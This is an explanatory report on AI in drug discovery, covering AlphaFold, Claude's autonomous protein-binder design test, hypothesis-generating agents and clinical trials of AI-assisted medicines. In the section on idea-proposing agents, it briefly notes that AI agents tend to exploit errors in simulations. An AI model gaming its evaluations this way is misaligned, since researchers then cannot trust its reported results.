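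The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team study how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. They knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81, helped them guess that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer. Further experiments supported the guess.

The effect had not reached drug development. Hill and Stein counted published tests of small molecules against each protein, one of the earliest steps towards a medicine, and saw no increase for proteins with newly revealed structures in the three years after the release. The data are noisy, three years is a short time, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so the count may have missed some activity. But Jones's model would predict this result. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule for it,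 but they have no reason to design one until somebody finds out that the protein matters in a disease.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025), whose work was supported by Google DeepMind, gives a more favourable assessment. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, although the researchers themselves saw no such increase. The papers were also about 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent, much like papers that build on other leading advances. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted another finding, that AlphaFold users submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. This could be true even if the total number of structures did not change, provided the people who adopted AlphaFold were already the most productive. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

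Greka describes a project in which AlphaFold did help produce a possible medicine. Many members of one family had died of kidney failure over several generations, and researchers traced the disease to a single mutation that makes a toxic protein build up in kidney cells. Greka's team spent more than five years identifying the drug target, molecules called cargo receptors that trap the protein there. An early compound worked poorly and seemed to put brain cells at risk. The team then used AlphaFold's picture of the receptor to design a molecule that fitted it properly, in what Greka calls an unusually short time. The molecule cleared the toxic protein from human cells and from mice, and the team is now preparing for trials.

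### Claude's designed proteins

AI can now design new proteins as well as predict the shapes of natural ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether its model Claude could run a whole minibinder design project by itself. Minibinders are small proteins that stick tightly to a chosen target. Specialists usually need weeks or months for each target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

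Claude ran open-source programs that specialists already use. For each target, it read the published research and chose where on the surface to aim. It used one set of programs to generate protein backbones, another to choose the amino acids, and a third to predict whether the result would bind. After several rounds of improvement, it ranked its best 30 designs. Anthropic had written it a prompt of about 16,000 words describing how experts run such a project and which programs to consider. The prompt didn't specify where to aim on any target, and nobody gave Claude scientific advice once it had started.

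Anthropic tried two versions of the task. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview each had 48 hours and a $50,000 computing budget to work on 14 targets at once. In the other, Mythos Preview had 24 hours and $10,000 for each of 16 targets, and Opus 4.8 worked on three of those targets under the same limits. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound, without knowing which model had designed each protein or how Claude had ranked it.

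One target clumped together in the tests and gave no readable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude produced at least one binder for 14 of those targets. Mythos Preview did best when it worked on one target at a time, with 35% of its designs binding. It also had nearly three times as much computing per target in that setup, so the improvement may not have come from concentrating on one problem.

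Anthropic compares these rates with the 10% to 15% it says is typical today, a figure it took from a public collection of designs. The comparison is loose because the targets for those designs may have been easier or harder. Adaptyv's past design competitions allow a closer comparison because the same laboratory tested the entries in the same way.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
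|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| GDF-8, inactive form | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The differences on the last two targets are small enough to be due to chance. Adaptyv, which sells this kind of testing, still writes that Claude beat the hit rates of all its competitions. The technical report, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), calls the comparison "not a controlled benchmark". The competitions had different rules and budgets, and Claude's reading material included the results of four of them. Nobody gave a team of human experts the same targets, programs and money. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude designs binders as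 well as or better than leading human experts, but the technical report states that it does not claim Claude would beat an expert with the same tools.

Some individual results are still impressive. In Adaptyv's measurements, Claude's top design for RBX1 bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner of that competition. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound to TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation. Several expert groups had reported no success with TNFα, which the arthritis drug Humira works by blocking.

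Claude's failures became clear only when the proteins were made and tested. None of its 90 designs for binding a bacterial protein called MBP worked, and only three of 90 bound to an artificial protein called BBF-14. Yet the prediction programs had given those designs nearly the same confidence scores as designs for targets on which Claude did well.

Other groups are getting similar results. Biohub (2026) released open protein models in May and reported that binders designed with them worked in the laboratory. Claude used one of those models, ESMFold2, along with other programs to rank its designs.

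These results don't show that Claude designed a medicine. The two companies tested whether the proteins bound to their targets, but nobody tested whether they changed what the targets did. Most of the targets were already well studied, which probably made them easier than a protein nobody has worked on. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are an unusual type of drug and says that binding is only the first step even for the usual types.

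### From ligand to drug

Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million known bioactive ligands, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, counted 2,626 approved small molecules and 1,372 approved biologics, which are medicines, such as antibodies, that come from living cells. The gap shows that ligands were already plentiful before AI began to design them, but it isn't a failure rate, because nobody tried to turn most of those ligands into drugs.

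A medicine needs many properties besides binding, and it needs them all in the same molecule.

| Property | What a medicine has to do | What a binding test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Change what the target does, often by blocking it | The molecule may cling to a spot that doesn't matter |
| Selectivity | Leave most other proteins alone | The test covers the target and few other proteins |
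| Solubility and stability | Dissolve and stay intact | The molecule may clump or fall apart in the body |
| Absorption and distribution | Reach the diseased tissue in sufficient amounts | The test brings molecule and target together directly |
| Breakdown and removal | Last long enough to work | The test has no liver or kidneys |
| Safety | Do little harm at the dose that works | Some harm appears only in a whole body, or after months |
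| Manufacture | Come out the same in every large batch | The test needs only a trace |
| Benefit | Improve the patient's disease | The target may be only a by-product of the disease |

Improving one of these properties often worsens another. For example, chemists can often make a molecule bind more tightly by adding a greasy group of atoms, but greasy molecules dissolve poorly in water. A program that optimises binding alone may therefore produce a molecule that binds more tightly but works less well as a drug.

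Researchers learn little from testing a medicine in animals unless the molecule also binds to the animal's version of its target. Twist tested 233 of Claude's designs that bound to human targets against the mouse versions, and 130 bound to those too. The results varied widely by target, from 68 of 69 for TREM2 to 2 of 36 for a cancer target called PD-L1.

An early test reveals much more about an antibiotic. Researchers can put the drug in a dish with the bacteria that cause the infection and see whether the bacteria die, so they measure function as well as binding. Drug Target Review (2026) reports that an AI system called CAMPER designed a chain of 12 amino acids that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to identify halicin, another antibiotic compound. A compound that works in a dish may still poison the patient or never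 reach the infection, but the target is much less in doubt, because killing the bacteria that cause an infection usually helps.

### Agents that propose the idea

People chose the targets for Claude's task, but Amodei's virtual biologist would also have to decide what to work on. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose biological hypotheses: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes both as teams of AI agents that criticise and improve one another's proposals, overseen by human experts. Co-Scientist relies on researchers to keep steering it. Robin can also analyse the results of certain kinds of experiment and revise its hypotheses to fit.

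Robin's best-known proposal is a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested ripasudil, a drug that doctors mainly use for glaucoma, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). Co-Scientist has proposed treatments for a type of leukaemia, and people then tested them in the laboratory. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the hypotheses in both papers are mostly simple, of the form "this drug will work for that".

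Simple hypotheses can still be valuable. Doctors have already given ripasudil to people, so its developers know a good deal about its safety and manufacture. But glaucoma drugs of this type act at the front of the eye, and macular degeneration damages the retina at the back. Enough of the drug would have to reach the retina, and the dose might need to be different.

It is also hard to tell from a few successes how good an agent's judgement is, because if researchers test enough existing drugs on diseased cells, some will look promising by luck. A convincing trial would mix the agent's suggestions with drugs picked by human experts and drugs drawn at random, and the laboratory would test them all without knowing which were which. If the agent's choices worked three times as often as the experts' choices, that would be strong evidence of skill, but only at finding new uses for old drugs, which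 is a much smaller achievement than inventing a technique as important as CRISPR.

The model of cell responses that Greka hopes for would go further, letting researchers compare possible targets on a computer before spending years on one. To be useful, its predictions would need to be more accurate than crude guesses a biologist could work out on paper, such as assuming that the effect of switching off two genes is the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone.

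If agents do become good at this, ideas will stop being scarce. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall almost to zero while the cost of testing one barely changes. They work at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious motive to play down what AI can do. Without changes to how research is organised, they write, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". Simulations can weed out some bad ideas, but they are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit errors in the simulation.

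### What robots can and can't do

Machines can already do much of the bench work, as Adaptyv's laboratory shows. A customer uploads the design as a string of letters. The laboratory turns it into DNA, and robots add the DNA to a mixture of the parts that cells use to build proteins. Instruments then measure how strongly each new protein sticks to its target. These steps suit robots because they are the same for every protein. About 95% of Claude's designs came out as usable protein, which Adaptyv says would have been headline news three years earlier.

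Adaptyv writes that anyone curious can already run a project like this from a laptop in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic budgeted $10,000 per target for computing, excluding laboratory work. Claude designed everything in a single round and never received the results. Adaptyv next aims to let an agent learn from each batch before designing another.

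Work with living animals is much harder to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that biologists constantly make small decisions based on faint signals, while factory robots repeat fixed movements. No machine can match the human hand, and a robot that could hold a wriggling mouse pup or feel that an electrode was slightly out of place may be years or decades away. Many of the experiments closest to testing treatments in patients still have to be done by hand.

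AI can also save time between experiments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a compound's identity and purity. Claude finished in 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum used to confirm the compound's identity, and most of the four days was spent waiting for staff who had other work to do. This was a single sample, and in a follow-up test Claude overstated what had changed, then caught the mistake in its own check. But if a chemist has to see each result before making the next molecule, saving a few days each time would add up.

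### Why old data are hard to reuse

Drug companies and universities have decades of experimental records, but these are hard to turn into training data for AI. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says there are "piles and piles of data". "We don't know how to clean this stuff up and categorize it," he adds, and he isn't sure that anyone can. Much of it is in paper notebooks or in the files of obsolete programs. The people who recorded it were not thinking of machine learning, and often left out details that later turned out to matter.

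Tidier record-keeping would have solved only part of the problem. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano compare biological data with the photographs that taught computers to recognise objects. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a cat. But whether a compound damages the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's age and sex, and what other medicines the patient takes, so two laboratories can report opposite answers and both be right. Even a compound's solubility depends on how one measures it. There are also far fewer biological examples to learn from. A standard image collection had 14 million pictures, while a list of drugs with records of whether they injure the liver had 1,036 entries.

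Results from different laboratories are also hard to combine. Cells grown in a dish change over the years, so an experiment from 2010 may have used cells that behave differently from today's. Greka warns that the same procedure may give different data in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Cambridge, England. A model trained on both sets of data may treat differences between the laboratories as biological differences.

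A model can learn the wrong pattern from a biased dataset even when every entry is correct. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote, describes a program that learned to tell bitter compounds from others. The features it relied on most were pieces of sugar molecules. Many bitter compounds come from plants, which often attach sugars to the compounds they make, so the sugars were mostly a sign of plant origin. A chemist would spot this mistake at once because everyone knows sugar is sweet. If the program were predicting liver damage, the same kind of error could go unnoticed until a trial.

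Many researchers have therefore decided to produce new data. Naef and Bronstein (2026) argue in *Black-box data* that biologists need to change how they generate data as well as how they model them. EMBL, a European research organisation, will publish results from a project that looks for molecules that bind to little-studied proteins, because such data "just don't exist at the moment". The project will help most with predicting binding, though, the part of drug design AI already does best. Anthropic has released its results for all 1,320 designs, including the 966 that didn't bind. Scientists seldom publish failures, which are useful for training models.

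### What a laboratory success can establish

A laboratory test is better at ruling out a medicine than at showing that it will work. If a molecule doesn't bind to its target when researchers put the two together, it won't work through that target in a patient. If it does bind, most of the requirements in the table above are still untested. Adaptyv lists some of the next tests, which it describes as increasingly difficult: whether the molecule has the intended effect on living cells, whether it works in small lab-grown tissues that resemble organs, and whether it is safe and effective in a living body.

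How much researchers can infer about patients from a laboratory success also depends on what doctors already know from treating people. Claude's TNFα binders are new and have not been tested in patients, but doctors already know from Humira that blocking TNFα helps. If one of the binders blocked the protein safely, there would be good reason to expect it to work, though patients who already do well on existing drugs might gain little. Ripasudil, by contrast, has already been used in people, but not for macular degeneration.

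The kidney drug from Greka's laboratory has no results from human trials. The family's DNA is good evidence that the toxic protein causes the disease, and the drug removes that protein from cells and mice. Nobody knows yet whether removing it would save a person whose kidneys are already failing, or whether treatment would have to begin years before the damage starts.

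## Human trials of medicines that AI helped to make

A few medicines that AI helped to make have gone through human trials, though none labelled AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. Isomorphic Labs had not dosed a patient by the end of July, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI. The two candidates with the best late-stage results are a cancer vaccine for which AI only ranked mutations and a psoriasis pill that some people don't count as an AI drug.

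AI-enabled medicines are hard to count because the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a medicine. Each company and analyst decides what to include. One analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 counted 117 AI-enabled medicines that had entered human trials, while a trade tracker counted more than 173. Companies that are raising money also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role.

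### What AI contributed

AI may choose the target, design the molecule, rank the options for one patient or only speed up routine work. The table is ordered roughly from the largest role to the smallest.

| What AI did | Medicine | Disease | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Encouraging Phase II, now in Phase III |
| Proposed the target | BEN-2293 | Eczema | Failed in Phase II |
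| Found a new use for an existing compound | REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Ended after Phase II |
| Designed a molecule for a known target | DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Ended after Phase I |
| Improved an antibody against a known target | GB-0895 | Severe asthma | In Phase III |
| Helped design a molecule for a known target (disputed) | Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Succeeded in Phase III |
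| Ranked tumour mutations for each patient | Intismeran | Melanoma | Succeeded in Phase III |
| Scheduled production | Intismeran | Melanoma | No separate result |

The success of a medicine near the top of the table would reveal more about what AI can do than the success of one near the bottom, though medicines near the top aren't more likely to work. If rentosertib works, that will be some evidence that AI can pick good targets, which Koller considers the harder problem. Doctors already knew GB-0895's target was a good one, so its success would mostly confirm that AI can improve a molecule.

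### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live three to five years after diagnosis. Established drugs such as nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the disease but do not stop it.

Researchers at Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, began by training target-finding software called PandaOmics on data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. They also had it predict promising targets using only data from before a fixed date, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. They then filtered the results for proteins of a type that small molecules can block and that were novel enough for a patent. This left a short list, from which they chose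 TNIK, an enzyme that relays signals that lead to scarring. So AI proposed the target, but people had decided what sort of target they wanted, partly for commercial reasons.

The researchers next needed a molecule to block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how, once they knew the shape of the site where a drug could attach, AI generated molecules that would form a chemical bond there. The design also included a greasy group of atoms to fill a deep pocket in the enzyme.

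Ren and colleagues (2024) reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate ready for formal safety testing. Those stages usually take at least four years, according to Garfinkle's figures. Development since then has gone at a more ordinary pace. Insilico named the candidate in early 2021 and announced the first dose in a Phase III trial in September 2026, about five and a half years later (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

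The Phase I trial, in 78 healthy volunteers, raised no serious safety concerns, and a separate Phase I trial in China had similar results. In the Phase II trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks while staying on their usual medicines. The researchers tracked forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Blood levels of some proteins linked to scarring also fell.

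Untreated patients lose around 200 millilitres a year, so a true gain of nearly 100 would be remarkable. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients. The trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine* gave 95% confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for the average change in each group. These were 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the drug's advantage over placebo between nothing and about 250 millilitres.

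The true figure is probably lower in that range than the headline 98.4, which comes from the best of three dose groups. The best result among several small groups is usually partly due to luck. The trial was designed mainly to check safety, and lung capacity was a secondary endpoint. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years.

The results are also less certain because some patients stopped taking rentosertib, most often due to liver problems or diarrhoea. If three or four people leave a group of 18, the average depends heavily on who stayed and how the researchers filled in the missing measurements. Side effects were common in every group, affecting 83% of patients at the two higher doses and 71% of those on placebo.

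Other drugs for this disease have looked promising at the same stage. Bexotegrast, which AI did not help to make, slowed the loss of lung capacity over 12 weeks in Phase II, with a larger effect at higher doses. Its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a bigger trial in 2025 over safety concerns.

The Phase III trial should settle most of these doubts about rentosertib. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, so even the first volunteer won't finish until September 2027. Success would be good evidence for the target but weaker evidence for Insilico's method of finding targets. By April 2026 Insilico had nominated 30 candidate compounds, and with that many attempts one might work even if the company's software were no better than an experienced biologist. The other candidates' results will help show whether rentosertib was a lucky pick.

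### A cancer vaccine for one patient

Intismeran autogene, a personalised cancer vaccine from Merck and Moderna, has much stronger evidence behind it than rentosertib, but it involves much less AI. Like other vaccines, it trains the immune system, but doctors use it to treat people who already have cancer. In this case, they give it after surgeons have removed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to try to stop it from coming back.

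Mutations in a tumour produce abnormal proteins. Fragments of these proteins, called neoantigens, appear on the surface of the cancer cells, where T cells (immune cells that can kill cancer cells) may recognise them. Intismeran is mRNA that carries instructions for up to 34 neoantigens from the patient's own tumour. The patient's body makes the fragments, and the immune system learns to attack cells that display them.

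A melanoma can have hundreds of mutations, so Moderna has to choose which to include in each patient's treatment. Holen (2023), then Moderna's head of development for cancer drugs, explained the process in *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*. Moderna sequences genetic material from the tumour and the blood, and AI algorithms predict which neoantigens are most likely to provoke an immune response. Holen also described a separate algorithm for scheduling production, which is a serious problem when every patient needs a different product.

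Choosing neoantigens well is hard. Each must bind to the patient's HLA molecules, which display protein fragments on the surface of cells and vary from person to person, and T cells must then respond to it. One widely used program for predicting binding, NetMHCpan-4.0, was trained on 85,217 measurements. *Advances and Challenges in mRNA Cancer Vaccines* reports that, for well-studied HLA types, the program scores a fragment that binds higher than one that doesn't about 85% to 90% of the time. It does worse on rare types, for which it had few examples, so patients with those types may get a less well-chosen vaccine if a company relies on such a program.

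Binding also doesn't guarantee that a neoantigen will work. *Personalized mRNA Neoantigen Vaccines in Cancer* distinguishes neoantigens that a computer has predicted from those that researchers have found on tumour cells and those that they have seen T cells attack. A vaccine with 34 predicted neoantigens may contain far fewer that have any effect.

In the Phase III trial, INTerpath-001, researchers randomly assigned 1,137 patients to the vaccine intismeran or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. Both groups also received pembrolizumab (sold as Keytruda), an antibody that helps T cells attack tumours. The main endpoint was how long patients lived without the cancer returning. According to The ASCO Post's *INTerpath-001 Trial of mRNA-Based Individualized Neoantigen Therapy*, the companies announced in August 2026 that the trial had met this endpoint and a second one, survival without spread to distant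 parts of the body.

The detailed results followed on 22 October, and Steinzor (2026) reported them in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*. Half the patients had been in the trial for more than two years.

| Result | Intismeran and pembrolizumab | Placebo and pembrolizumab | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 |
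| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 |
| Severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects of treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% | |

A hazard ratio of 0.58 means that, at any given time, recurrence or death occurred at 58% of the rate in the placebo group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. After two years, roughly one more person in every eight was alive and free of melanoma with the vaccine than with placebo. About half the patients on the combination had a fever, and about half had pain at the injection site.

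The vaccine made no difference for the first six months, when the hazard ratio was 0.99. After that it was 0.42, as Merck (2026) also reported. This pattern makes sense if the immune system needs the full course of up to nine injections, one every three weeks, to build a strong response. The later figure is less reliable than the overall result because it covers only patients who had no recurrence in the first six months. But the two groups had done equally well until then, which makes a serious imbalance between them less likely.

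Nobody knows yet whether the vaccine helps people live longer. The companies report a favourable trend, but too few patients have died for a firm answer. Avoiding a recurrence is valuable in itself, since it spares people further surgery, drugs and fear.

Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought the vaccine was likely to win approval but said that giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well and cost less. MarketWatch's *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026) reports that it may take several years to find out which approach is better. INTerpath-001 can't compare the two, because everyone in it had surgery first. A good result in melanoma also doesn't guarantee one in other cancers. The companies are running three Phase III trials in lung cancer, with main results estimated for 2030, 2033 and 2034, according to an August summary of the programme by Merck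 (2026).

### How much the algorithm contributed

The trial showed that the vaccine works in these patients, but it couldn't show how much of the benefit came from AI. Both groups received pembrolizumab and only one received the vaccine, so the difference between them measures the combined effect of the mRNA, the use of the patient's own mutations, and the algorithm's choice of which mutations to include.

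To separate these, researchers would need a third group whose vaccines were identical except that a simpler method had picked the mutations, such as taking the 34 that the tumour expresses most strongly or choosing 34 at random. If the hazard ratio in that group were also 0.58, the algorithm would not have improved patients' outcomes, whereas a ratio of 0.90 would mean that it accounted for most of the benefit. The results the companies have published are consistent with either outcome.

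Because the vaccine includes 34 neoantigens, it is harder to tell how much the method of choosing them matters. If a tumour has only 40 usable mutations, any method will pick nearly the same ones, but if it has 400, the choice matters much more. Including so many may also protect against error, because the vaccine can work even when most of the predictions are wrong. If the vaccine's advantage was larger in patients with more mutations, that might suggest the choice matters, but it could also be because the immune system recognises such tumours more easily.

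Trials are unlikely to include a third group soon. The difference between two working vaccines would probably be smaller than the difference between a vaccine and a placebo, so the trial would need more patients. Moderna would also have to give some of them a vaccine that it expected to be worse. A cheaper test would be to take blood from vaccinated patients and check whether their T cells respond more often to the neoantigens that the algorithm ranked highest. This would show whether the predictions were accurate, but not whether better predictions had prevented recurrences.

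Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but say it is more about decisions for individual patients than about developing drugs. That is fair, although their description of patients receiving "an existing medicine" fits only the pembrolizumab. The vaccine is a new product for each person, and making it in time requires some automated way to sift that person's mutations. AI may therefore be essential to the vaccine even if a simpler program would have chosen the mutations just as well.

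### New molecules for known targets

Zasocitinib is the strongest candidate for the first successful AI-designed pill, if it counts as one. It blocks a signalling protein called TYK2 to treat psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches of skin. In a Phase II trial of 259 patients, psoriasis improved by at least 75% in about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses, compared with 6% of those on placebo. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had also worked better than placebo in two Phase III trials.

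The biotechnology company Nimbus designed zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger. The core of that software uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, and machine learning helps extend the calculations to many more molecules. Some people call this AI because it can sift a huge number of possible molecules, while others object that it is computational chemistry, which drug companies have used for decades. If physical simulation counts as AI, some medicines from the 1990s may also have to count as AI-assisted.

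Software did not identify zasocitinib's target, TYK2. Geneticists had found that people born with certain variants of the TYK2 gene have a lower risk of psoriasis, and another company's TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, had been on the market since 2022. Zasocitinib is good evidence that software can help chemists make a better molecule once they know the target.

The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate:Biomedicines. It blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. Doctors already prescribe an antibody against TSLP, tezepelumab, which patients inject every four weeks. Generate used AI to engineer an antibody that would bind tightly and last longer. In a Phase I trial with 96 patients, the amount of the drug in the body took about 89 days to fall by half. The company hopes that two injections a year will be enough.

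Generate began the first of two Phase III trials of GB-0895 in December 2025, and plans to include about 1,600 patients across both. Nine months later, Insilico gave rentosertib to its first Phase III patient and called its trial the world's first for a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". That claim holds only if improving an antibody, as Generate did, doesn't count as generating a drug. If GB-0895 succeeds, people with asthma will need fewer injections, which would improve their daily lives but not cure them. There would still be some doubt about how much credit AI deserves, because engineers could already make antibodies last longer without AI.

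Several other medicines have produced encouraging early results. Recursion is testing REC-4881 in people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the bowel with growths that can turn cancerous. The typical patient's growths had shrunk by 43% after 13 weeks and by 53% after 25. The trial had no placebo group, but these growths seldom shrink that much by themselves. Iambic Therapeutics reported that in an early trial of IAM1363, tumours shrank substantially in 28% of the patients it could assess, including some who had already tried other drugs for the same target. Such results justify larger trials, though tumour shrinkage is only a stand-in for outcomes such as longer survival.

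### Programmes that ended

DSP-1181 was probably the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia, a British company, designed it with the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. It acts on a serotonin receptor that researchers had known about for decades. The companies said in January 2020 that the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years.

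Two years later the companies had abandoned the drug. Sumitomo said little more than that the Phase I results had not met its criteria. The results were not published, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the drug caused side effects, failed to reach the brain in sufficient amounts or had some other fault. AI had saved perhaps three and a half years of research, but the drug never reached a trial that tested whether it helped patients.

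The failure of BEN-2293, an eczema cream, is more informative. BenevolentAI, a company in London, used AI to look for connections across scientific papers and biological data, and identified a family of proteins called Trk receptors that seemed to drive both the itch and the inflammation of eczema. BEN-2293 was meant to treat both by blocking these receptors. In a Phase II trial, 91 adults used the cream or a placebo for 28 days. The cream was safe, but in April 2023 the company reported that it had not improved either itch or inflammation. BenevolentAI stopped work on it and cut about 180 jobs.

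The most likely explanation is that blocking these receptors doesn't help much with eczema, which would make BEN-2293 an example of the problem Koller described, a drug aimed at the wrong target. But too little of the drug may have got through the skin, or four weeks may have been too short.

Recursion took a different approach with REC-994, a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain can bleed or cause seizures. Researchers switched off a gene linked to the disease in human cells and photographed the cells. Then they tested many compounds on the cells and used AI to find those that made them look healthy again. REC-994, an existing compound, seemed to do so.

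In the Phase II trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug met the main goal, which was safety. On brain scans, the malformations had shrunk in 50% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Each group had about 20 patients or fewer, so the difference was only a few people. Recursion kept following the patients, and the later data did not confirm the improvement. In May 2025 the company ended the programme and two others as part of a wider round of cuts.

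REC-994 is a worrying precedent for rentosertib. Both drugs did well on a secondary measure in a small trial designed mainly to test safety, and in both trials the highest dose produced the best result. Rentosertib may still succeed, especially as its effects on lung capacity and on blood proteins are consistent with each other, but its Phase II result is a weak basis for predicting the outcome of Phase III.

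Other programmes have ended for different reasons. Schrödinger stopped a leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients in its Phase I trial died from causes related to the treatment. Verge Genomics used AI to find a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The company hoped the drug would lower a marker of nerve damage in patients' blood, but the marker rose.

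A company can drop a drug for financial reasons even when the molecule does what its designers intended. Absci used AI to design ABS-101, an antibody for inflammatory bowel disease, and early Phase I results showed that it lasted longer in the body than the first drugs of its kind. Absci then decided not to fund further development and began looking for a partner to take over. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped another drug, which it had licensed from Exscientia, while cutting costs across the company. It would be unfair to count either drug as a scientific failure of AI, but neither has yet helped a patient outside a trial.

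## Success rates and productivity figures across the drug industry

Most medicines fail in human trials however researchers found them, so one failed eczema cream or one successful vaccine can't show whether AI improves the odds. That requires counting the results of many medicines. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first such count. They found that AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I 80% to 90% of the time, well above the industry's past average. In Phase II the rate was about 40%, similar to the industry's past average for that phase.

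### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues looked at more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Their broad definition included new molecules, vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had proposed. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 compounds that had finished Phase I succeeded. Only ten had Phase II results, and four of those succeeded.

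With such small numbers, chance could have affected the results considerably. The Phase I result is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 97%, and the Phase II result with a rate from about 12% to 74%.

The size of the Phase I advantage also depends on the comparison. Historical averages run from 40% to 65%, but the FDA's rule of thumb is that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). If AI drugs had that same 70% chance, 21 or more out of 24 would succeed about one time in 25. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it may be modest.

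PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, views the Phase II figure more favorably, comparing the 40% with a current industry average of 29% in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about one time in three.

The study came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies and stands to gain if they invest in new technology, but it published an unremarkable Phase II figure. In the firm's summary of *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth writes that AI could improve results further, especially in Phases II and III.

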